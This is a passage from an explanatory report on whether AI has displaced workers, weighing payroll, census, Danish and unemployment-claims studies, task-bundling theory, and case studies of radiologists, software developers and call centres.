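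*What the jobs report won't show* (Moretti, 2026), an article on Ramp's own site, reports that by early 2026 the freelance marketplaces' share of spending had fallen to 0.10 percent and the AI companies' share had risen to 5.98 percent. Of the firms that used freelancers in 2022, 58.5 percent had stopped completely. But AI's share rose about ten times as much as the marketplaces' share fell, so most of the AI spending must have been for something other than replacing these freelancers.

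The fall probably wasn't all due to AI either. Because Stevens selected firms that were using freelancers in 2022, some would have stopped anyway. The heaviest users had also spent unusually large amounts in late 2021, so part of the later fall may be a return to normal.

Moreover, AI agents could complete only 2.5 percent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index in 2025, after most of the fall had already happened. If AI caused the fall, the most likely explanation is that employees used it to do the work themselves, since an employee can make a passable flyer with ChatGPT even if an agent can't replace a designer. In the messages Chin and Richmond studied, making promotional material was the most common marketing task among people outside marketing.

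High hourly pay doesn't explain why firms cut freelancers first, since those in the Remote Labor Index earned about $22 an hour on average, well below the average American wage. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, expects AI's effects to appear first among the workers firms can most easily stop using. A firm can stop buying freelance work without paying severance or reorganising a department, so it may replace a $22 freelancer before an employee who costs several times as much.

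## Have the most exposed occupations lost jobs or pay?

The best-known forecast about AI and work came in May 2025, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios that within one to five years AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. Records up to autumn 2026 show nothing on that scale. The clearest losses are among people in their early twenties, and economists disagree about how much of the loss AI caused.

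### Amodei's forecast since 2025

Amodei has changed his emphasis several times, as Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" that would take over less skilled work first and then move up to more skilled work. In May he argued that if AI does 90 percent of a job, people will do the other 10 percent and produce about ten times as much. In June he suggested that lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology, and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income.

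In July, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, reported that unemployment hadn't risen more among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude than among other workers. He used newer data than in his study with Massenkoff. Overall unemployment was 4.2 percent in June, and there were roughly as many vacancies as unemployed people. McCrory attributes these results to AI's uneven abilities. Every occupation in the Labor Department's database includes tasks that Claude doesn't handle, and complex work still needs people to direct the AI and catch its mistakes.

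He doesn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the following year. He accepts that hiring of young people into exposed jobs has weakened, and that the disruption could be much larger if AI begins to automate innovation. Amodei's five years run until May 2030, so his forecast hasn't failed yet.

### Office employment as a whole

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports estimates by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, which a former commerce secretary co-founded. American white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000, or 2 percent, since April 2023, to roughly 31.9 million, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The estimates must use a narrow definition of white-collar work, because management, professional, sales and office jobs together employ far more than 32 million Americans.

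They also estimate that 1.5 million white-collar jobs are "missing" compared with the 2005–19 growth trend. This larger figure assumes that the trend would have continued without AI. They think employers mostly hired fewer people and laid off few, and they accept that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

Total employment is still growing. Employers added 165,000 jobs in October 2026, and the government raised its figures for August and September by a combined 84,000, according to PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026).

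The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, tracks how the mix of occupations is changing. In October 2025 it found no discernible disruption in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, according to Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025). Its October 2026 update found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). But losses confined to a small group of workers would barely change these broad measures.

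### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest evidence of job losses comes from ADP, the largest American payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses ADP's data to track employment through September 2025 in five groups of occupations, sorted by exposure to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 16 percent relative to the least exposed, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The estimate controls for firm-wide changes, so a company-wide hiring freeze wouldn't add to the gap.

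Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) revised the paper in August with data to June 2026. They now emphasise a simpler comparison, which covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers at firms present in the data throughout. Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grown by about 10 percent in the other three. So

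shortfall = 1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 19 percent

By the same measure, the shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. If it kept growing at that pace, it would reach about 36 percent by May 2030. Even if AI caused the whole shortfall, that would be less than Amodei's figure of half, though better AI could make the shortfall grow faster.

The effect on total employment is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups in November 2022. An 11 percent fall in employment among that 57 percent comes to less than 0.7 percent of all jobs, while employment in the whole sample grew by about 6 percent. Even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, employment grew by about 4 percent. McCrory and the Yale researchers can therefore find no general effect even though employment fell among young workers in the most exposed groups.

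Hiring weakened more in exposed occupations after 2022, but young workers in those occupations didn't leave or lose their jobs more often than other young workers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether the way people use AI matters, using Anthropic's records of which tasks users hand over to Claude (automation) and which they work through with it (augmentation). Among otherwise similar occupations, one standard deviation more automation (a fairly large difference) was associated with a fall in employment of about 10 percentage points for 22- to 25-year-olds and less than 1 point for workers over 50. More augmentation was associated with slightly higher employment among people over 40 and no clear difference among the young. Higher interest rates alone wouldn't obviously produce this pattern.

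The firm-level method behind the 16 percent figure has held up less well. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers' own summary, reports that the method's results still pointed the same way after they improved how they match job titles to occupations, but depended more on the exact set-up.

The payroll figures also seem to exaggerate the national effect. From 2022 to 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 13.2 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth in the payroll data. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the gap was only 2.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The gaps were similar in professional, information and financial services, at 23.1 points in the payroll data and 21.3 in the survey. The two sources differ mainly in education, health and public administration,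 where the survey shows exposed jobs growing faster. Part of that difference may come from changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey.

Government records from employers support the general pattern. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, groups jobs by industry and state. In the most exposed fifth of these groups, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. Tucker estimates that interest rates could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline.

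### Did the decline start before ChatGPT?

If AI caused the decline, it should begin or speed up after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Frank and colleagues tested this with monthly records of unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025. For each state and each of 22 broad occupational groups, they calculated

unemployment risk ≈ claimants who last worked in the group ÷ people employed in the group

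The study also compared the risk of claiming unemployment benefits in more and less exposed groups. Office workers usually claim less often than builders or cleaners, and the gap widened during the pandemic, when many office workers could work from home. It began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and disappeared in some quarters between 2023 and 2025. By then, risk in the most exposed occupations had levelled off, although AI was improving and spreading.

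The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, which fits the timing better. Frank and colleagues ran a statistical model in which interest rates could affect exposed occupations more than others. ChatGPT's release seemed to have a large effect on exposed occupations when the model left out interest rates, but the months after the release showed no significant extra effect when it included them. Simply comparing exposed jobs before and after November 2022 could therefore lead researchers to attribute the effects of higher interest rates to AI.

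But interest rates rose during roughly the same years in which AI spread through offices, so a model has little information to separate their effects. The records also miss people who never got a first job, since they usually can't claim unemployment insurance. If firms respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners, as the payroll data suggest, claims would hardly change. The occupational groups are also broad, and one includes every computer and mathematical job, from beginners to senior engineers.

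To cover new graduates, Frank and colleagues used 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. They compared each graduating class's share of newly started jobs in exposed occupations with its share of all newly started jobs:

job gap = 100 × (share of exposed jobs − share of all jobs) ÷ share of all jobs

For example, if the class of 2022 takes 10 percent of all first jobs that start in a month but only 8 percent of the most exposed ones, its gap is −20. The classes of 2021 and 2022 did worse than earlier classes at getting the most exposed jobs, and the difference appeared before ChatGPT's release. There was no such difference in the least exposed jobs. But recent classes also got fewer well-paid jobs of other kinds, which suggests that the graduate job market was generally weak.

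Frank and colleagues also cite New York Fed research, which found that vacancies in exposed occupations began to fall before ChatGPT, and that junior and senior vacancies fell at similar rates. The Burning Glass report, however, found that in industries where AI use is widespread, entry-level jobs' share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021. In the whole economy, that share hardly changed. The two findings may cover different periods, and job postings are an imperfect guide to hiring.

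Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that exposed and unexposed jobs were already diverging before ChatGPT, but they argue that this can't explain the whole gap. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic boom and were complete by November 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards. The gap also kept widening as interest rates stabilised and then fell.

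Frank and colleagues reply that the gap's gradual widening fits their account, in which the decline began before ChatGPT. They add that the gap shrinks when the payroll researchers control for education, as it would if the job market had weakened for all new graduates.

### Interest rates, remote work and degrees

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the payroll data to test several alternative explanations. Each row below shows the difference in employment growth since November 2022 between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, for workers aged 22 to 25. An estimate smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

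| Allowing for | Difference, percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Interest rates make almost no difference here, in contrast to Frank and colleagues' result. But the measure of interest-rate sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how office employers reacted in 2022.

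Controlling for education halves the gap, from roughly 18 points to 9. But education and exposure are hard to separate, because graduates make up at most 35 percent of workers in every occupation in the least exposed fifth. If AI is best at the formal knowledge that universities teach, controlling for education removes part of AI's own effect. If the education measure reflects something else, such as the pandemic's damage to students' learning, the 9-point figure is closer to the truth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as a range.

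Over-hiring by technology companies is probably a minor part of the explanation. Excluding computer occupations leaves the gap about the same, and excluding technology firms shrinks it only slightly. These results also count against a tax explanation that Frank and colleagues raise. From 2022, American firms had to spread the tax deduction for software development over five years, which made programmers more expensive to employ but could hardly explain fewer young people in customer service.

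The geographic pattern could reflect either AI adoption or a reversal of heavy pandemic hiring in technology. In the states where people use Claude most, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19 percent, and the fall was smallest in the states that use it least. Frank and colleagues found that unemployment claims among computer workers rose in a few states, including California and Washington, after ChatGPT's release. These states adopted AI early, but they also have large technology industries that had hired heavily during the pandemic.

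Remote work is a harder explanation to dismiss. The economists Lambert and Schindler used online career profiles and job postings and found that remote work accounted for much of the link between AI exposure and weak junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied their method to payroll data and still found a separate link with AI. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found some evidence in official survey data for June to August 2026 that unemployment among recent graduates was higher in occupations that allow remote work.

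Fairlie and Wu's main finding is that graduate unemployment in summer 2026 didn't rise significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed makes the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but it still didn't rise significantly. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst and took a job in a shop counts as employed, so the unemployment rate could stay the same even if graduates were getting worse jobs.

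The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* finds that unemployment has risen over the past three years for young people both with and without degrees. Because graduates are much more likely to work in exposed jobs, the institute, a Washington research group, concludes that AI probably isn't the cause. Rodgers and Kassens, writing for the St. Louis Fed, describe a "low-hire, low-fire" economy that is hard on anyone looking for a first job. According to Higher Ed Dive, they link about a third of the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds to growing demand for AI skills, which raises the requirements for beginners. That third doesn't measure displacement, since demand for AI skills can grow without AI taking over the work.

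### Employers that adopted AI and employers that didn't

Exposure scores estimate what AI could do in a job, so they can't show whether a particular employer cut jobs because it used AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) comes closer by linking a late-2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in Denmark to official monthly records of pay, hours and occupation up to December 2024. The workers were in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, office clerks, software developers, lawyers and teachers.

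They used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect of AI = change in adopters' pay since November 2022 − change in non-adopters' pay over the same period

Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9 percent more than similar workers who didn't use them, and other users earned 4 percent more, but these gaps were as large before ChatGPT existed. After accounting for these earlier gaps, Humlum and Vestergaard found average effects on pay and hours close to zero and could rule out any larger than 2 percent. They found the same for people who used chatbots every day and for those who reported saving over an hour a day.

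They also found that early-career employment in exposed occupations declined in Denmark, as it did in the United States, but by about the same amount whether or not the employer encouraged AI use. If AI use were directly replacing beginners, their employment should have fallen more where employers encouraged it. Those workplaces also showed no unusual change in total employment, hiring or departures.

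AI could still be responsible in ways that comparing users with non-users would miss. Firms might hold back on hiring because they expect to use AI later, or lose business to competitors that already use it. Humlum and Vestergaard think such spillovers were small, partly because the 11 occupations kept a stable share of about 20 percent of the country's working hours and pay. However, Frank and colleagues discuss an American study that found junior employment falling from 2023 at firms that advertised for generative-AI specialists, relative to firms that didn't. Junior employment in that study was already flattening in mid-2022, though.

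The Danish data also stop in December 2024, when AI agents could complete very little office work on their own, so the data can't help explain why the American gap widened further in 2025 and 2026. But most of the gap had opened by the end of 2024, and the Danish data cast doubt on how much of that part came from AI.

### Pay

In the payroll data, base salaries in more and less exposed jobs have changed similarly since 2022. Pay grew a little more slowly for people of all ages who stayed in exposed jobs at the same firm. The pay of young people starting new jobs stayed about the same relative to others. The data don't include bonuses, commission and shares, which are a large part of pay in some of the most exposed occupations, such as software development.

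New graduates may have lost more. *Graduating into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) scored each college major by the AI exposure of the jobs its graduates usually take. In the version the Census Bureau published in September 2026, initial employment of the most exposed graduates fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13 percent. Some of the lost pay came from graduates moving to lower-paying sectors, which may explain why salaries within each occupation look stable in the payroll data. A graduate who works in a restaurant after failing to get a programming job lowers the average pay of graduates but not of programmers.

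Frank and colleagues found a related change in estimated salaries. Before December 2022, graduates whose first job was more exposed to AI earned more, but about 70 percent of that advantage then disappeared. Graduates whose courses covered more of what language models can do had slightly shorter job searches and slightly better pay, which suggests that AI has not made those skills worthless. The model that estimated salaries used job titles, employers and locations, so it may miss changes in actual pay.

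In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) report large pay losses among established workers. They compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of Claude use to identify the exposed ones. After 2023, real wage growth was 6.7 percent lower in the exposed occupations, with no detectable effect on employment. They estimate the loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. Most of it fell on low-paid workers. The estimated decline was 10.7 percent in the lowest-paid quarter and 24.3 percent among service workers, while top earners saw no significant change.

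If this is right, AI has so far hurt low-paid workers more than well-paid ones. But an occupation's average also changes when its workers change, and pay in restaurants and warehouses rose unusually fast after the pandemic, which may make exposed low-paid jobs look worse by comparison. The Danish study followed the same individuals and found no loss in any of its 11 occupations, so Edlich and Slok's larger figures are probably weak evidence unless individual records support them.

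### Which jobs weakened first?

The records support the claim that hiring weakened in exposed office work before it did in manual work, at least in the United States. Young people's employment grew in the less exposed occupations, which include most building, cleaning and care work. Office workers also lost much of their usual advantage over manual workers in avoiding unemployment, although in most quarters they were still no more likely to claim benefits. It is unclear how much of this AI caused, because office employers had hired heavily during the pandemic.

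The evidence on which office jobs are affected first is weaker, because none of the main studies sorts office jobs by pay. The payroll study comes closest, grouping occupations by the share of their workers who have degrees. In occupations where more than 70 percent have degrees, young people's employment fell whether or not the work was highly exposed. Where fewer than 30 percent do, the most exposed occupations shrank while the least exposed grew, and this gap extended to workers up to age 30. Exposed jobs that don't usually require a degree include bank tellers, file clerks, bookkeeping clerks and receptionists. In this kind of work, a few years' experience seems to have protected people less than it did in graduate jobs.

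Graduates have lost opportunities in better-paid work too. Frank and colleagues report that after ChatGPT's release, the class of 2022 got an unusually small share of first jobs in every tenth of the pay scale except the lowest three.

In the payroll data, employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups of occupations grew by about 10 percent between late 2022 and June 2026. If hourly pay alone determined who lost work to AI, experienced workers in exposed occupations would have had the largest losses, because they generally earn more than beginners.

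## Why are clerks and junior staff affected before the best-paid professionals?

Since 2022, employment of experienced, better-paid people in occupations exposed to AI has grown, while employment of beginners has fallen. This may be because AI is worse at the experienced workers' tasks, or because laws, customers and the way firms organise work protect these workers. Comparing office and manual work at similar pay helps show how much of the order of automation depends on wages and how much on what software can do.

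### Four kinds of work

The table uses Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores:

| | Office work | Manual work |
|---|---|---|
| **Low-paid** | Data entry clerks 0.833, telemarketers 0.792 | Janitors 0, dishwashers 0 |
| **High-paid** | Software developers 0.868, lawyers 0.432 | Oral surgeons 0.036, construction trades 0.069 on average |

Electricians earn more than data entry clerks, and surgeons earn more than either. If wages alone set the order of automation, employers would automate surgeons' work first, then electricians', then clerks'. Clerks would come first if the order depended on how easily software can do the work.

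Clerical work came first in both the records of Claude use and the payroll data on young workers. Ease of automation therefore explains the gap between office and manual work much better than pay does.

Cleaners and shelf stackers are a less clear case, because their low wages give employers little reason to buy machines, as in Feng and Graetz's fast-food kitchens, but the machines also mostly don't exist. Economist Benjamin Jones's essay *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (AI Frontiers, 2026) gives shelf stacking as an example of work that still has no "amazing machine".

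Within office work, neither pay nor ease of automation fully predicts which jobs are affected first. Developers and data entry clerks have similar scores for ease of automation but very different salaries, and beginners have fared worse than senior colleagues in the same occupation.

### Expert and inexpert tasks

Accounting clerks and inventory clerks seemed to have equally poor prospects when computers arrived, because both kept records and did calculations by fixed rules. Since about 1980, accounting clerks' wages have risen 39 percent and their employment has fallen 32 percent. Over the same period, inventory clerks' wages have fallen 13 percent and their employment has risen 175 percent.

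Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, attribute the difference to which tasks computers took over. Accounting software did the filing and basic arithmetic and left people the difficult reconciliations. In warehouses, scanners and stock systems took over the tracking and pricing, which had required training, and left people the counting and stocking. The remaining accounting work was harder, as in proofreading, while the remaining warehouse work was easier, as in taxi driving.

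Autor and Thompson scored tasks in 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018 by how specialised the words in the task descriptions were. When an occupation's score rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18 percent, whether it had gained or lost tasks overall. Specialised vocabulary is an imperfect sign of skill, but it let them score thousands of tasks without first deciding which were difficult. Separately from the effect of specialisation, occupations that lost tasks tended to lose both pay and jobs.

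Proofreading is a chore for a professor but expert work for an editorial assistant. Similarly, when AI writes routine code, senior engineers have more time for design, while junior engineers lose the main work they were hired to do. This may be why AI has helped senior staff and hurt beginners in the same occupation.

But the theory also predicts that entry-level pay will fall and that employment may rise, because people with less training can now do the work. So far the reverse seems closer to the truth. Employment of young American developers has fallen by about 20 percent, according to *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (Tech Times UK, 2026), while starting salaries in the payroll data have barely moved relative to other jobs. Perhaps the loss of tasks has so far outweighed the lower barrier to entry, or perhaps the newcomers who build software with AI have other job titles.

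Clerks in the same occupation can also fare differently. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, used the job and pay histories of a group of Americans to estimate how good workers are at 38 kinds of task, and simulated what happens when language models automate information processing. In the simulation, clerks who chose the job because they were good at handling records leave for other work and lose a lot of pay. Clerks who are better with customers or at coordinating other people stay and earn more. The biggest gains go to people who move into clerical jobs because the work no longer requires skill at paperwork. Average pay in the most exposed occupations rises even though many of the original clerks are worse off, so occupational averages could hide these losses.

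### When the remaining tasks become more valuable

Automating part of a job can make the person doing the rest more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, model a job as a set of tasks whose qualities multiply, so one badly done task spoils the whole product. The name refers to the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The economist Alex Imas explains the model in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*:

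output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Here q is the quality of each task, which is proportional to the time spent on it if a person does it and fixed at θ if a machine does it.

Suppose a worker has eight hours for four tasks, an hour of work adds one unit of quality, and θ is 2:

| Tasks the machine does | Worker's hours on each remaining task | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 16 |
| 1 | 2.67 | 38 |
| 2 | 4 | 64 |
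| 3 | 8 | 64 |
| 4 | none | 16 |

The machine does its one task only as well as the worker did at the start, but output more than doubles because the worker has more time for the other three. Even a machine with a quality of 0.85, less than half the worker's, would raise output slightly. Once the worker has one task left and all day to do it, the machine would have to be four times as good as it is now to match the worker. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual exposure scores, which add up tasks one by one, overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other.

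The protection could end suddenly. If θ reached 8, the machine would match the worker on the last task too. One reader of Imas's essay warned that workers in such jobs might become more and more valuable until employers stop needing them.

The example exaggerates the gain, because a lawyer who spends all day on one letter won't write it four times as well. If quality grew with the square root of time instead, automating the first task would raise output by 54 percent rather than 137 percent. The gain also depends on the worker having other tasks worth doing better. A management consultant who no longer has to make slides can spend longer with the client, while a clerk who only enters data has no other task to spend the time on.

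Imas therefore thinks jobs with few tasks are at the greatest risk. A firm has far more reason to spend $10 million automating a task if it is the last one left in the job, because the firm then saves the whole wage. So he is more worried about truck drivers and warehouse staff than most exposure rankings would suggest. If he is right, trucking would be an exception to the rule that office work is automated first, as driverless taxis already are.

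But a large employer can partly get around this obstacle. If AI takes over one of twenty equal tasks from each of twenty workers, the firm could share out the rest and manage with nineteen people. Having many tasks protects workers only when the remaining work is hard to reassign. Few jobs are as narrow as data entry. Freund and Mann found that a single kind of task takes up more than half the working time in only 2 percent of occupations.

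### Jobs that are hard to split

*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) examines what makes it hard to separate the tasks AI can do from the rest of a job. In a weak bundle, a firm can cheaply give one task to AI and leave a person with a narrower job. In a strong bundle, separating the tasks costs too much, so AI helps the worker, who still provides the whole service.

Garicano gives the example of travel agents in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*. Booking a flight was easy to separate from the rest of the job, and employment of American travel agents is now more than 60 percent below its dot-com peak. The agents who remain moved into planning expensive trips, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 percent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 percent in 2025.

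His other example compares accountants with clerks in the same field. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment of accountants and auditors, whose median pay is $81,680, will grow by 5 percent by 2034, while employment of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks will fall by 6 percent. Accountants' spreadsheets may be as easy to automate as clerks' ledgers, but accountants also apply tax law to a particular client and sign audits that banks rely on. Accountants could still do worse than the bureau projects.

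Garicano names three things that hold a job together:

- Unpredictable requests. A routine call about a fault can turn into a dispute over the customer's account, and passing the call back and forth between AI and a person is expensive.
- Tasks that improve each other. A radiologist who has spoken to the patient reads the scan better.
- Shared responsibility. When AI drafts and a person signs, clients and regulators still want someone to hold responsible if the work is wrong.

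Liability and licensing tend to protect better-paid work from automation. For example, only someone with the right credentials may prescribe a medicine, which CEPA, a policy institute, cites as an obstacle to automation. Mistakes in low-paid office work usually matter less, so it is easier to automate. Software makes 94 percent of content moderation decisions at Facebook and 98 percent at Instagram, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*.

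A legal requirement for a signature may not protect many jobs, though. If the law requires one partner to sign an audit, a firm could keep the partner and let AI do most of what the juniors did. Gans similarly argues in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (2026) that protecting a bundle of tasks can preserve the top job while eliminating the less expert one below it, whose holder used to do the automated task. The effect may be strongest where juniors prepare work for a senior to approve, as in law firms, audit firms and investment banks.

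Tacit knowledge, the know-how that people can't put into words, protects professionals less than it did before language models, but a model can't learn what nobody records. Garicano argues that managers depend on information that colleagues share only with people they trust and may withhold to keep their bargaining power. Managers also decide matters that no contract covers, and a firm can fire them if they decide badly. An experienced manager is more likely than a new graduate to have both this information and the authority to make these decisions.

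### Prices and demand

The effect of AI on employment also depends on demand elasticity. If the price falls in step with the labour needed,

employment after ÷ employment before = A^(ε − 1)

where A is how many times more each worker produces and ε is the elasticity of demand. If output per worker doubles, employment falls by 29 percent when ε is 0.5, stays the same when ε is 1 and rises by 41 percent when ε is 1.5. Hourly pay doesn't appear in the formula, so a well-paid occupation can grow while a badly paid one shrinks, or the other way round.

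Benjamin Jones adds that spending shifts towards whatever remains hard to automate. American farms sell corn for about 10 cents a pound, but a one-pound bag of corn chips costs about $4, because people still do much of the processing, transport and shop work. If AI made drafting contracts almost free, clients would spend most of their legal budgets on the advice and negotiation that still needed a lawyer, and the lawyers who did that work could earn more.

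He warns that this works only if AI is much cheaper than people. If it is only slightly cheaper, workers lose tasks but prices barely fall, so customers have little reason to buy more. Office work that needs careful checking may be close to this case, because most of its remaining cost is human time, as in GDPval.

### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better within five or perhaps ten years. The number of active radiologists in the United States has since grown by about 10 percent. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9 percent in a year, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Hinton said in 2025 that he had been speaking only about image analysis.

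AI did spread in radiology. By 2025 American regulators had cleared more than 700 radiology models, though most detect a single finding in one type of image. Reading images is also only part of the job. A study of three hospitals in 2012 found that it took up 36 percent of radiologists' time. A reader of the Works in Progress article objected that the total time included teaching, meals and procedures that many radiologists don't perform, so the share is probably higher for a typical radiologist.

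Demand for scans has grown too. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at one Vancouver hospital became 27 percent more productive on ordinary X-rays and 98 percent on CT scans. Between 2000 and 2008, imaging per insured American patient rose 60 percent, partly because doctors could get results in half the time. An ageing population has raised demand since then, and some hospitals now have backlogs of more than a month, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026).

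Legal and insurance rules also protect radiologists. Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor makes the final reading, and many malpractice policies exclude diagnoses that software makes alone. *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* (West, 2025) argues that most workers have no such protection, so their jobs may not survive AI the way radiologists' jobs have. One commenter replied that regulators might relax the rules if the software were good enough.

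West is right that the rules limit what radiology can show about other jobs. The rules apply to every scan, so they protect many more jobs than a rule requiring one signature for a whole audit. But they can't explain why hospitals want more radiologists than in 2016, which depends on demand.

Radiology is also still training beginners, and its residency programmes offered a record 1,208 posts in 2025, 4 percent more than the year before. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, argues that trainees still need to learn to read scans, because doctors can't safely hand over a task unless they can tell when the machine is wrong. Software engineers need the same ability to check AI's code, but they have no equivalent of a residency, so each company can leave the training to others. Autor and Thompson expect new kinds of apprenticeship to appear if this becomes a widespread problem.

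The shortage extends to lower-paid staff who work with patients and machines. The San Francisco Bay Area is short about 600 imaging technicians, according to *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Mike Jones, 2026).

### Software developers

The United States had more software developers as a share of its population in 2025 than in 2021, and their average salary had risen slightly, to about $148,000, according to *The data does not show mass unemployment* (Lemire, 2026). Software development is highly exposed to AI, well paid and subject to few legal barriers, so it should be among the first occupations to shrink if pay and ease of automation together determined displacement.

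Job postings for developers have also partly recovered from a deep fall. They rose by almost 15 percent between February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, and July 2026, while all American postings fell by 7 percent. They were still 27.5 percent below their pre-pandemic level, according to 中财网's *AI工具后软件开发岗位反弹 招聘增近15%* (2026), which uses data from the job site Indeed. These figures imply that postings were about 37 percent below that level in early 2025. The timing fits the idea that AI tools raised demand for software, but doesn't prove it.

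Senior jobs made up 71 percent of the growth in postings between May 2025 and May 2026, according to DoNews' *AI兴起推动美国高级软件开发岗增长15%* (2026), an automatically written summary. This fits the idea that AI does the routine programming while experienced people direct and check it. It also fits Demirer and colleagues' theory of chains, since firms often gave juniors the early steps, which nobody checks separately.

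Some employers still want beginners. CEPA cites the e-commerce company Shopify, which is hiring more interns because they use AI in the most interesting ways. The recovery may be ending. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) reported in November that demand for engineers had stalled and openings for designers were at a record low, while product managers, who decide what a team should build, were doing well.

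### Customer service and translation

Call-centre work is cheap per hour but easy to automate, and companies have tried to automate it early. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 agents. In 2025 its chief executive said that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again. The same year, Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 jobs after introducing a voice bot, then reversed the decision within weeks and apologised.

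These reversals could happen even if the software handled most calls well. A bot that handles nine calls in ten may still leave the calls that matter most, and managers can easily underestimate how many people those need. Garicano's co-author Yanhui Wu found that a customer service firm in Hangzhou, China, which had used a specialised model for two years, still needed human agents to notice what customers weren't saying and to avoid arguments that might spread on social media.

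An AI assistant can also improve junior agents' work by helping them learn faster, according to research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that Autor and Thompson cite. Autor and Thompson warn that this benefit may not last. Teams of a person and a computer briefly played better chess than either alone, until human help no longer improved the computers' play. Models have improved a great deal since Klarna's first attempt, so its reversal is weak evidence about what a company could automate in late 2026.

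There is less evidence on translators, although they rank first on Microsoft's measure. In a survey by Britain's Society of Authors in early 2024, 36 percent of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI. Respondents chose to take part, and many were probably freelancers, whom clients can easily drop. The same software may displace a translator of product manuals, who does one easily separated task, but help a court interpreter, who also has to be present, ask witnesses to repeat themselves and answer for mistakes.

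### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

In February 2026 Jack Dorsey announced that his payments company, Block, would cut its staff from 10,000 to fewer than 6,000, saying that AI tools meant it needed fewer people. Snap, which makes Snapchat, has also cited AI when cutting staff.

A company's explanation for its layoffs isn't strong evidence of the cause. Investors probably prefer to hear that a company has become more efficient than that it hired too many people, and Block had roughly tripled its staff between 2019 and 2022. Executives may also cut jobs because they expect AI to do the work later, or to free up money to spend on AI. Either reason would link the layoffs to AI without showing that it had replaced anyone yet.

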